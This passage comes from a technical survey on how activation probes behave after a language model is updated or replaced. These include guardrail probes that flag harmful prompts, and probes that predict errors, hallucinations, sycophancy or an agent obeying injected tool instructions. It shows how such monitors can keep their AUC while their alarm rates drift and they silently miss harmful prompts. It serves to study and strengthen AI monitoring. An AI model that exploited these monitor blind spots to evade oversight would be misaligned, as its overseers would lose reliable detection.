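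There is even less evidence on how fine-tuning affects probes. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) examined linear probes that detect hallucinations, or false statements by the model, before and after fine-tuning with small adapters. Detection changed inconsistently across datasets and models, and sometimes got worse. Comparing overall detection before and after an update can't show whether the probe no longer fits the model or the errors have become harder to detect.

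## Why can a predictor's ranking survive an update while its alarms go wrong?

Most results on updated models so far are AUCs. An update can leave the AUC unchanged while moving the scores of many cases across the predictor's threshold.

Suppose a probe flags harmful prompts, and its scores for benign prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean score. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the probe flags 9.2% of benign prompts. The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed.

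In the table, harmful prompts score two standard deviations higher than benign ones on average, with the same spread.

| What the update does to the scores | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Raises them all by one standard deviation | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Lowers them all by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Stretches them by 20% around the benign mean | 2.6% | 52% | 0.92 |

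A fall in the scores is harder to notice than a rise because its only visible effect is fewer alarms. Strict thresholds are also more sensitive to shifts in the scores. Raising the scores by one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by about 5 if the target false alarm rate was 5%, by 9 if it was 1%, and by 18 if it was 0.1%.

### False alarms after sixteen real updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on released models. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and froze both. They then ran the same prompts through the new model. They covered 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. The table shows six of these tests.

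| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Recall before, after | AUC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 0.40, 0.79 | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 0.37, 0.43 | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, before and after preference training | 1.05 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.986, 0.986 |
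| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.74, 0.37 | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table shows a ratio of 17.4 instead of 15 because it averages the ratio over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. In the last row, false alarms almost disappeared, but the probe missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. That release also changed how the model handles long inputs, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

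No AUC in the 18 tests changed by more than 0.0058. Updates can damage the ranking too, since AUC often fell by 0.05 or more for the fine-tuned models that Duan studied. But a check based on his criteria would have passed all 18 cases here.

The first nine tests all started from a base model, and false alarms at least doubled in eight of them. In the other nine, most of which started from a chat model, false alarms at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim can't attribute this difference to the kind of update, because they gave the models plain text in the first group and mostly used chat templates in the second.

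Tsatsos saw a similar rise, although his probes kept their AUC on distilled models. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

### The mean and spread of benign scores

Two numbers explain most of the change that Shire and Kim measured: the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their model turns each old score s into

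new score = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many new scores reach the old threshold. For example, suppose the mean rises by half a standard deviation and the spread grows by 20%. The old threshold is then (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 new standard deviations above the mean, and for a normal distribution 6.4% of benign prompts would exceed it. The shift alone would give 3.4%, and the wider spread alone 2.6%.

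Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second group before they had any scores for it. The group had nine updates with seven layers each, and the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of these 63 cases (90.5%). Many of the cases were easy to predict because they had hardly changed. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was right in 17, while a version that used only the shift in the mean was right in 9. The model needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false alarms it predicts, so it can explain the change but not forecast it.

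They also built a warning that needs no labels from the new model. It computes the mean and spread from the stored benign prompts that originally set the threshold, and treats both sets of scores as normal. With Φ as before and T for the threshold, the estimated change in false alarms is

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The warning goes off if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, G is 6.4. Shire and Kim tested the warning on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, using benign prompts that had not contributed to G. It caught 92% of the cases where false alarms had at least doubled or halved, while the check based on AUC caught only 2%. In the other cases, the warning correctly did not go off 90% of the time.

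Simply counting how many stored prompts exceed the threshold worked about as well, catching 94% and staying silent in 89%. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that few benign prompts score near a strict threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many are needed to measure a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r:

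n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 benign prompts, and a rate of 0.1% takes 64,000. With only 1,000 prompts and a rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 63% of the rate, so we could detect a large change but not a small one.

The choice of training data seems to affect how far the scores move. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of about 1.6 with the general data and about 10 with the safety data, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. But they trained only once on each dataset, and longer training did not increase the error.

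### Re-setting the threshold

If the scores have moved but their order has not, choosing a new threshold fixes the problem. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. In the nine tests of the first group, the false-positive rate on other benign prompts averaged between 0.98% and 1.02%. This required no new labels and one pass through the model.

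Setting a new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily recall. In the Mistral test, recall had risen from 40% to 79% at the old threshold, but it fell to 35% at the new one. The apparent gain in detection had come from flagging more cases overall.

Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, recommends doing this for every release of a detector. His method converts each release's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always means a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so systems that use the scores can keep their settings. On credit-card transactions held out from the fit, the actual false-positive rate at 0.5 was 0.1005%. That test confirms that the scale works for a single model, but it doesn't show whether the scale holds after an update.

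Realigning the activations, which can recover lost AUC, is a much less reliable way to restore the false-positive rate. For all 18 tests and nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Shire and Kim mapped the new model's activations back towards the old model's, then applied the old probe and threshold. The false-positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when the map was fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 when the map allowed only rotations and reflections. The AUC stayed high throughout, but it was already high without realignment.

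A new threshold can't restore a weakened signal. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, used simulated scores to compare this problem with a shift in the scores. Shifting every score left the AUC unchanged but lowered accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550. A new threshold recovered 91% of a large loss of this kind, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened. Varshney recommends plotting each prompt's new score against its old one. If the points lie close to a line, the scores have only shifted or stretched. If they scatter widely, the predictor probably needs retraining.

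### A better model makes alarms less reliable

Alarms can also become less reliable when the scores stay where they were, because precision depends on the failure rate. With failure rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a predictor has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and the old model failed on 20% of cases while its successor fails on 5%.

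| Per 1,000 cases | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 50 |
| Failures flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Successes flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |

The predictor still separates failures from successes as well as before, but most of its alarms are now false. Someone who checks every alarm may reasonably stop trusting the predictor, even though the model has improved.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large this effect can be, using a detector that searches share-index futures prices for economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates with official records of which announcements were real. The detector's precision was 100% where all the candidates were real, 91% where 82% were, and 18.3% where only 10.5% were. The average precision on the first two sets, about 95.5%, would therefore have been a poor estimate for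 the third. The formula, with the recall for that third set, gives 17.7%.

Menzies and colleagues reported a software defect predictor for PC2, a NASA data set, with 72% recall and a 14% false-positive rate. In 2007, Zhang and Zhang pointed out that its precision was only 2%, because just 23 of the 5,589 modules were defective, and called such predictors unsatisfactory for practical use. Dekhtyar (2007), with Menzies and two others, replied that raising recall often requires lower precision and that imprecise detectors are useful in many domains.

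Gray, Bowes and colleagues calculate in *Further Thoughts on Precision* that the predictor flagged about 796 modules, 17 of them defective. An engineer would have to inspect about 47 flagged modules to find each defective one, which is a lot, but choosing modules at random would take about 243 inspections. They also found that flagging the 796 longest modules would have given the same result, so the improvement over random choice is a poor argument for the trained predictor in particular.

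The false-positive rate has not changed, so resetting the threshold to match the original rate does nothing here. To restore precision, the team has to raise the threshold and accept lower recall. If the scores in the example follow normal distributions with equal spread, restoring 67% precision on the successor lowers the false-positive rate to 1.2% and recall to 44%. Whether that is worthwhile depends, as in software, on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. The predicted probabilities need correcting whether or not the team raises the threshold. If failures and successes each keep the same distribution of scores, a score that corresponded to a 50% chance of failure on the old model corresponds to about 17% on the successor.

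### Alarm counts can't separate the two causes

A team might hope to learn the new failure rate from the number of alarms. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed a method for this that needs no labels from the target. With two classes, it comes down to solving for π in the share of cases flagged, q = πR + (1 − π)F:

π = (q − F)/(R − F)

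In the example, the predictor flags 24% of the old model's cases and 13.5% of the successor's. The formula correctly gives (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 5%.

The method assumes that only the failure rate has changed, so an update that also moves the scores breaks it. Suppose the successor again fails on 5% of cases, but all scores also rise by 0.44 standard deviations, which raises recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%. The predictor now flags 23.5% of cases, and the formula gives a failure rate of 19%. The team would conclude that almost nothing had changed, although only 19% of the alarms are right.

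A repair can also set the threshold too high. Shire and Kim tested one that moves the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of live traffic before and after an update. This worked when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the repair raised the threshold to offset the extra harmful prompts, as it would if the update had raised the scores. The false-positive rate dropped to between 12% and 31% of its target in the seven tests on one dataset, and recall dropped to about 21% to 23%.

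Known benign prompts avoid this confusion, because their scores don't depend on how many harmful prompts are in the traffic. But they need to resemble the benign prompts the probe will score in use. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study, *The Base Case*, in which a new threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the benign inputs came from the same population used to set the old threshold.

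### Why a behaviour label needs new outcomes

A prompt's benign label depends only on the input, so a team can reuse benign prompts after every update. The equivalent for a predictor of wrong answers would be a list of questions that the model answers correctly, which changes with the model.

Suppose a team has stored 1,000 questions that the old model got right, and the successor gets 50 of them wrong. If the predictor works well, those 50 will have some of the highest scores on the list. If the team sets the threshold to flag 1% of the list, the predictor flags only about 10 questions, so it catches at most 10 of the 50 new failures. The list also leaves out questions that the old model got wrong and the successor gets right. These probably have high scores too, so the actual false-positive rate will be above 1%. To set the threshold correctly, the team has to run the successor on a sample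 of questions and grade its answers, which also gives the new failure rate.

Shire and Kim describe another concurrent study, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, on probes that predict the errors of a model that handles images and text. Further training mostly shifted the probes' scores while preserving their order. Re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs helped when the shift was the same for all cases. But no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update, the study found, because higher scores may mean either that the new model fails more often or only that the scores have shifted.

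The success rate at a given score can change even when the model does not. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. Probes trained on English still ranked many problems usefully in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem with probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole task. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks, although the model was the same. Another probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks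 in which the agent obeyed.

Collecting enough outcomes can be the main obstacle. Gao calculates that certifying a false-positive rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent cases without a failure. Each case must come from a different task, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 such cases, too few to certify even a rate of 10%.

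## Can a probe trained on one model be used on an unrelated model?

A successor starts from its predecessor's weights, so a probe trained on the predecessor can often still work on it. Models that different developers trained from scratch don't share starting weights, and their activations may even differ in length. Qwen2.5-3B produces 2,048 numbers at each layer and Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other.

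The coordinates of unrelated models don't correspond, even when their activation vectors have the same length. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos moved probes for unsafe responses directly between these two models. The average AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

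Researchers have tried two main remedies, and both use anchors, the unlabelled texts that both models process. One describes every input by its relation to the anchors. The other uses the anchors to map one model's coordinates to the other's.

### Angles to shared anchors

Bakker and Louizos replace an input's activations with a list of angles. If h(x) is the activation vector for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the new description is

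r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

where angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)). With 300 anchors, every model gives 300 numbers, whatever its width, and the 17th number always refers to the same anchor text. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can therefore score inputs in another. Moschella and colleagues introduced such descriptions in 2023 under the name relative representations.

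In an invented case with two activations, model B holds the same information as model A but with the axes turned by 90°, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| A question the model fails | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| A question the model answers correctly | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Failed question: angles to the two anchors | 90°, 27° | 90°, 27° |
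| Correct question: angles to the two anchors | 0°, 63° | 0°, 63° |

A probe on model A's raw activations could use the weights (0, 1), which give the failed question a score of 2 and the correct one a score of 0. On model B, the same weights give the failed question 0 and the correct one 2, which reverses the ranking. Each question's angle to anchor 1 is the same in both models, so a probe that uses that angle works on either.

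Angles between activations also stay the same if one model's activations are all twice as long as the other's. They change if one model adds a constant to every activation or stretches one axis more than another. Real models are not rotated copies of each other, so only experiments can show whether the angles match well enough.

The most useful layer can also differ between models. To avoid choosing one, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles.

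### A rotation that matches the anchors

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, leave the activations alone and convert the probe instead. They run 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models, take the activations from a layer 60% of the way through each, and subtract each model's average. Call the results aᵢ in the source and bᵢ in the target for sentence i. A method called orthogonal Procrustes then finds the matrix R that minimises

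Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The constraint allows R to rotate or reflect the activations but not to stretch or shrink them, so minimising the sum is the same as maximising Σᵢ bᵢ·(R aᵢ). The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BᵀA, and the rows of A and B are the anchors aᵢ and bᵢ. With fewer anchors than dimensions, the anchors determine R on only part of the space, at most 599 dimensions for 600 anchors.

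In the example, R is the 90° turn. It changes the probe's weights from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). With the new weights, the question model B failed scores 2 and the one it answered correctly scores 0, as in model A.

One can also use a linear map that is free to stretch. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, show how to carry a probe through it. If the map turns a target activation h into an approximate source activation Mh + c, the source probe w gives it the score

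w·(Mh + c) = (Mᵀw)·h + constant

so the weights for the target are Mᵀw. They fit M by ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, use the same kind of map for models that handle images and text.

### What anchors provide that software lacked

Nam and colleagues had to match code metrics by the shape of their distributions because no file had been measured with both sets of metrics. An anchor provides that kind of paired measurement, since it gives two activation vectors for the same text, one from each model. A software team that could apply both sets of metrics to the same files wouldn't need to match them, because it could compute whichever metrics the predictor used. Researchers who work with language models can measure activations in both models, but they still have to match them because they can't make one model produce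 the other's features.

Bakker and Louizos also recreated the harder software situation by hiding which anchor was which. Using only the distances between anchors, they matched 20.7% of them correctly across models, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used this partly wrong matching kept more than 90% of their AUC. The loss could still be sizeable, since an AUC of 0.85 could fall to about 0.77 and lose nearly a quarter of its margin over guessing. Even so, blind matching seems to work better for anchors than for code metrics, where Chen and colleagues found no match for a third of project pairs.

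As with matched code metrics, though, the matched activations may still have a different relationship to failure in the two models.

### Which labels transferred

Only some of these experiments test failure prediction. The table groups them by whether the label is a property of the input, the correct answer to a question, or a failure of the model under test. For the angle method, it shows results from the source that the researchers chose because its probe did best on other labelled models.

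| What the probe predicts | Study | Transferred AUC | Native AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input:** harmful or harmless request | Alpman and Altun | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| **Input:** unsafe or only unsafe-sounding request | Alpman and Altun | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| **Input:** hard or easy mathematics problem | Alpman and Altun | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| **Correct answer:** true or false answer, TruthfulQA | Alpman and Altun | 0.824 | 0.873 |
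| **Correct answer:** right option of two, MMLU | Bakker and Louizos | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| **Correct answer:** right option of two, TruthfulQA | Bakker and Louizos | 0.731 | 0.891 |
| **Own failure:** wrong solution to a MATH problem | Bakker and Louizos | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| **Own failure:** unsafe response, two datasets | Bakker and Louizos | 0.864, 0.836 | 0.949, 0.875 |
| **Own failure:** false words in a response about an image | Shi and colleagues | 0.90–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
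| **Own failure:** giving in to the user's opinion | Alpman and Altun | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Properties of the input transferred best. Across 12 pairings of four Qwen and Gemma models, Alpman and Altun found that rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the native probe's margin over chance on their three input tasks, and 86% on TruthfulQA. The share kept is (transferred AUC − 0.5)/(native AUC − 0.5). In 18 more pairings, which added Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, the probes kept 94% to 99% on the input tasks and 87% on TruthfulQA. Sadeghi and Becker, who used ridge maps between three models, report 81% to 91% for the truth of TruthfulQA answers and the sentiment of reviews.

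However, transfer is least needed when the labels describe the inputs. A team that still has its labelled prompts can run them through the new model and train a probe on that model directly, without relabelling anything. Alpman and Altun recommend this, and see transfer as a solution when the original texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

They also found that a native probe needed at most 4 labelled examples from the target to match a transferred one for unsafe-sounding requests, 19 for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for the difficulty of mathematics problems.

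Combining probes from several models helped a little. Alpman and Altun rotated the probes of all models outside the target's family, scaled them to the same length and averaged them. On the three tasks with a noticeable gap between transferred and native probes, averaging closed 38% to 46% of the gap, but the gaps were so small that AUC rose by only 0.006 to 0.018. A native probe needed 6 labels to match the averaged probe on unsafe-sounding requests, 27 on TruthfulQA, and more than 64 on the other two tasks. Adding a second family of source models helped more than adding a third.

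### Do angles protect a probe from an update?

Bakker and Louizos also tested the angle method on updates to a single model, again with an input label. They trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to separate unsafe prompts from prompts that only sound unsafe, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and ordinary responses. The table shows the range of AUC losses for the frozen probes across four kinds of update.

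| Model | Raw activations, one layer | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The probes that used angles across six layers lost much less AUC than the ordinary ones. But at a single layer of the larger model, probes on angles lost more than probes on raw activations after all four updates, so the smaller loss may come from joining layers rather than from using angles. A probe on the raw activations of all six layers would help settle this. The joined probes also started with AUCs above 0.99, where a given loss of separation lowers AUC only slightly.

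### The right answer, or the answer the model prefers?

On multiple-choice questions, Bakker and Louizos trained one set of probes to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model was about to choose. The probes for the model's choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.98 or higher. Neither kind of probe alone predicts failure, which occurs when the model's choice differs from the correct option, so a correct-answer label is a poor substitute for a failure label.

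A probe for the correct option may also work partly by detecting which option the model prefers, because a model that is usually right usually prefers the correct one. Such a probe should do badly on a model that is often wrong, and the results fit this. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models on TruthfulQA, and every probe transferred to it was near chance, although the probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, transfer was generally better when the target model answered more questions correctly.

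Transfer between Llama models of different sizes followed the same pattern. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model itself. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance, and even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 0.682 there.

If this explanation is right, a high AUC on correct answers is weak evidence that the probe can predict errors, because the probe would tend to favour the wrong option whenever the model did. Testing the transferred probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong would show how often this happens.

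### Why simpler probes transferred better

Alpman and Altun got their best transfer results from the simplest probe, which uses the difference between class averages, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also did. Logistic regression and similar methods also account for how much the activations vary within each class. This usually improves predictions on the source model but can make them worse on a different one.

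Suppose the averages for failures and successes differ by 2 along activation x and by 0.2 along activation y. Within each class, the two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 for x and 0.1 for y. The best weights for the source model are each difference divided by the variance, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for x and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for y. Now suppose that in the target model, x predicts failure as before but the counterpart of y is unrelated to failure.

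| Probe | Weights (x, y) | AUC on the source | AUC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the source | (0.5, 20) | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Difference between averages | (2, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probe that is best for the source relies on y, so it loses most of its accuracy when y stops being useful. The simple probe hardly uses y and loses no accuracy.

Alpman and Altun found that real models differ in this way. Directions along which activations vary a lot line up better between models than directions along which they vary little. A probe's weights on low-variance directions are also unreliable, because they change a lot when the probe is trained on a different half of the data.

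The probe that does best on the source model can therefore transfer worse than a simpler one. For unsafe-sounding requests, logistic regression tuned on the source model had a transferred AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for the simple probe. More training data can also make transfer worse. With one mildly simplified kind of probe, going from 30 to 300 TruthfulQA examples raised the native AUC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUC from 0.72 to 0.62.

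### Why better-fitting maps transferred worse

Every map Alpman and Altun tried that was more flexible than a rotation fitted the anchors better. With 20,000 anchors, ridge regression explained 66% of the variation in new anchor activations, compared with 41% for a rotation with the best overall scale. But probes transferred with ridge regression had a lower average AUC over the four main tasks, 0.870 compared with 0.891 for the rotation. Probes transferred with neural networks also did worse than those transferred with the rotation.

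Alpman and Altun attribute this to flexible maps shrinking some directions. Ridge regression is fitted to keep the average error on the anchors low, and a direction that hardly varies in the anchor texts adds little to that error. In the simplest case, the regression multiplies a direction of variance v by v/(v + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. With λ = 1, a direction of variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one of variance 0.1 keeps 9%.

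The map may shrink directions that the probe needs. In the SQuAD sentences, a quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variance. The other three-quarters held about 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and about 40% of the mathematical difficulty probe's. Ridge regression compressed the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most, whereas a rotation doesn't compress any direction.

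This is consistent with the advice against relying on low-variance directions. That advice exists because probes lose accuracy when they give too much weight to directions that vary little within each class of the labelled examples. Maps lose accuracy when they shrink directions that vary little in neutral text, because true and false statements may still differ a lot along those directions.

Anchors that resemble the task reduce the problem. Using unlabelled TruthfulQA examples as anchors instead of SQuAD raised the transferred probe's AUC on TruthfulQA from 0.806 to 0.857, though some of that gain may come from the shared format of the examples.

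The choice of anchors also affects the comparison between the two remedies. Alpman and Altun reran the angle method on their four main tasks and got an average AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.878 for their best rotated probes. They used SQuAD sentences as anchors for both, whereas Bakker and Louizos took anchors from each task's own training data. The result favours rotation when only neutral text is available, but it doesn't show which method is better with task-specific anchors. None of the four tasks involved predicting a model's failures.

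Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, seem to find the opposite. They trained a map that builds each layer of one model from a mixture of the other model's layers, and tested it on 42 pairings of seven small models. The map reconstructed activations better than all the alternatives. It was also the best at transferring a probe that detects hallucinated trivia answers, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69.

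Their other results agree more with Alpman and Altun. One measure of reconstruction is how often a mapped activation is closer to the correct target activation than to any other. This happened 54% to 63% of the time with separate linear fits for each pair of layers, but only 3% to 4% of the time with a method based on optimal transport. Yet the probe's AUC was higher with optimal transport (about 0.64) than with the linear fits (about 0.60). Their comparison didn't include a rotation.

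### Wrong solutions to mathematics problems

The clearest test of failure prediction is Bakker and Louizos's experiment on MATH. Four models from different families wrote solutions, and a probe used the average activations over the first 128 tokens to predict whether the final answer would be right. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.752. Choosing the source model whose probe did best on the other labelled models raised this to 0.780. Probes trained and tested on the same model had an AUC of 0.818 when they used the same angles as the transferred probes, and 0.779 when they used raw activations from one layer.

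The loss is larger at a strict threshold. When the threshold was set so that 10% of wrong solutions were classified as correct, the native probe identified 49% of the correct solutions and the transferred probe identified 39%.

A transferred probe may largely be detecting how difficult a problem is. Models often fail on the same mathematics questions, and Alpman and Altun's results show that a probe for hard problems transfers with almost no loss. To test whether the probe detects anything more, one could compare it with a predictor that reads only the problem's text, and score it separately on problems where the source and target models disagree.

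Transfer failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which was not among the four models. The transferred probe had an AUC of 0.524, while a native probe reached 0.787, so the activations contained a usable signal that the transferred probe missed. Unusual failures probably don't fully explain this. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes for this model's success still tracked human difficulty to some extent, so a probe that recognised hard problems should have done better than chance.

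Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS is the only model in this comparison that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, called experts. Another possible cause is that it reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the opening of a written solution. Probes for the correct option in trivia questions did transfer to GPT-OSS, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the problem doesn't affect all labels.

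Changing both the model and the dataset lowered AUC more than changing the model alone. Angle probes trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.705 when tested on a new model and the easier GSM8K problems. With the model unchanged, the angle probe had an AUC of 0.753 on GSM8K and an ordinary probe had 0.630. For this change of dataset, an angle probe transferred to a new model was better than an ordinary probe used on its own model.

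### Unsafe responses and false words

Probes for unsafe responses use activations from the whole response, so they detect a failure as it happens instead of predicting it. Bakker and Louizos had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, label each model's responses to prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Transfer could work in one direction but not the other, as it did between Firefox and Internet Explorer. On BeaverTails, a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.83 on Mistral-7B, but a probe trained on Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.43 on Llama-3.1-8B.

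On GPT-OSS-20B, the AUCs were 0.58 for BeaverTails and 0.67 for Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because only 1.5% of the responses were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200. When both the model and the dataset changed, probes trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat had an AUC of 0.65, and those trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails had an AUC of 0.80. The Toxic-chat prompts were further from the BeaverTails anchors, which may explain the lower AUC of 0.65.

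Shi and colleagues report the highest AUCs for a model's own failures. They asked six models questions about images and labelled every word of each response as false or not. Their method, OmniProbe, trains a probe on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and maps the other models' activations into LLaVA's space. To fit the map, they had LLaVA read each of the other models' responses, so that both models' activations referred to the same words. In the test, the probe scored each model's responses using that model's own activations.

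The next table compares OmniProbe with native probes of a similar design. The F-measure depends on the threshold. OmniProbe used the threshold from LLaVA, while each native probe used one set for its own model.

| Target model | False words | AUC: transferred, native | F-measure: transferred, native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.0% | 0.907, 0.904 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| InternVL2-4B | 8.0% | 0.930, 0.936 | 0.56, 0.58 |
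| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.7% | 0.921, 0.929 | 0.47, 0.53 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.4% | 0.899, 0.910 | 0.42, 0.54 |

The probe's ranking of words transferred almost perfectly, but its decisions about which words to flag as false transferred less well. The F-measure fell most for the two models with the lowest share of false words. LLaVA's share was 15.6%, so its threshold may have been too low for models that make fewer mistakes.

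We can learn little from these results about predicting failures in advance. Once a model has written that there are three chairs, whether this is true depends only on the text and the image, so any capable model can check it. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate model on the image and the response, without the first model's activations, and its AUC was about 0.95 or higher for every target.

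Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced a hallucination detector called ACT-ViT in 2025. As Bakker and Louizos describe it, one large network learns from the labelled activations of several models, and a small adapter for each model converts its activations for the shared network. A new model needs its own trained adapter, whereas the angle method needs only one pass over the anchors.

### When models fail on different prompts

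Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, which they labeled by whether a model changed its answer to match an opinion the user had expressed. Even with a map between the models, transfer lowered the AUC over all 300 test prompts from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple probe.

The researchers then separated two possible causes. The probe may not fit the new activations, or the two models may give in to the user's opinion on different prompts. They first tested how well the source probe's scores on the source model predicted the target's behaviour, which requires no map. Then they moved the probe to the target's activations. The table shows average AUCs for prompts on which the user's opinion contradicted both models.

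| Activations | Behaviour to predict | Simple probe | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.913 | 0.907 |
| Source | Target | 0.800 | 0.715 |
| Target, after the rotation | Target | 0.798 | 0.527 |

The simple probe lost 0.113 when the behaviour changed but only 0.002 when the activations changed. The rotation worked, but the models gave in on different prompts. They behaved alike on 70% of these prompts, compared with about 59% expected by chance. Logistic regression lost about as much from the change in activations as from the change in behaviour.

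Over all 300 prompts, by contrast, about two-thirds of the simple probe's loss came from the change of activations. The experiment also covers only four models and 32 claims, so the exact shares are uncertain. But when two models fail on different prompts, even with a perfect map the probe still predicts the failures of the model it was trained on, and correcting that requires labels from the target model.

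## When should a predictor be reused, repaired or retrained?

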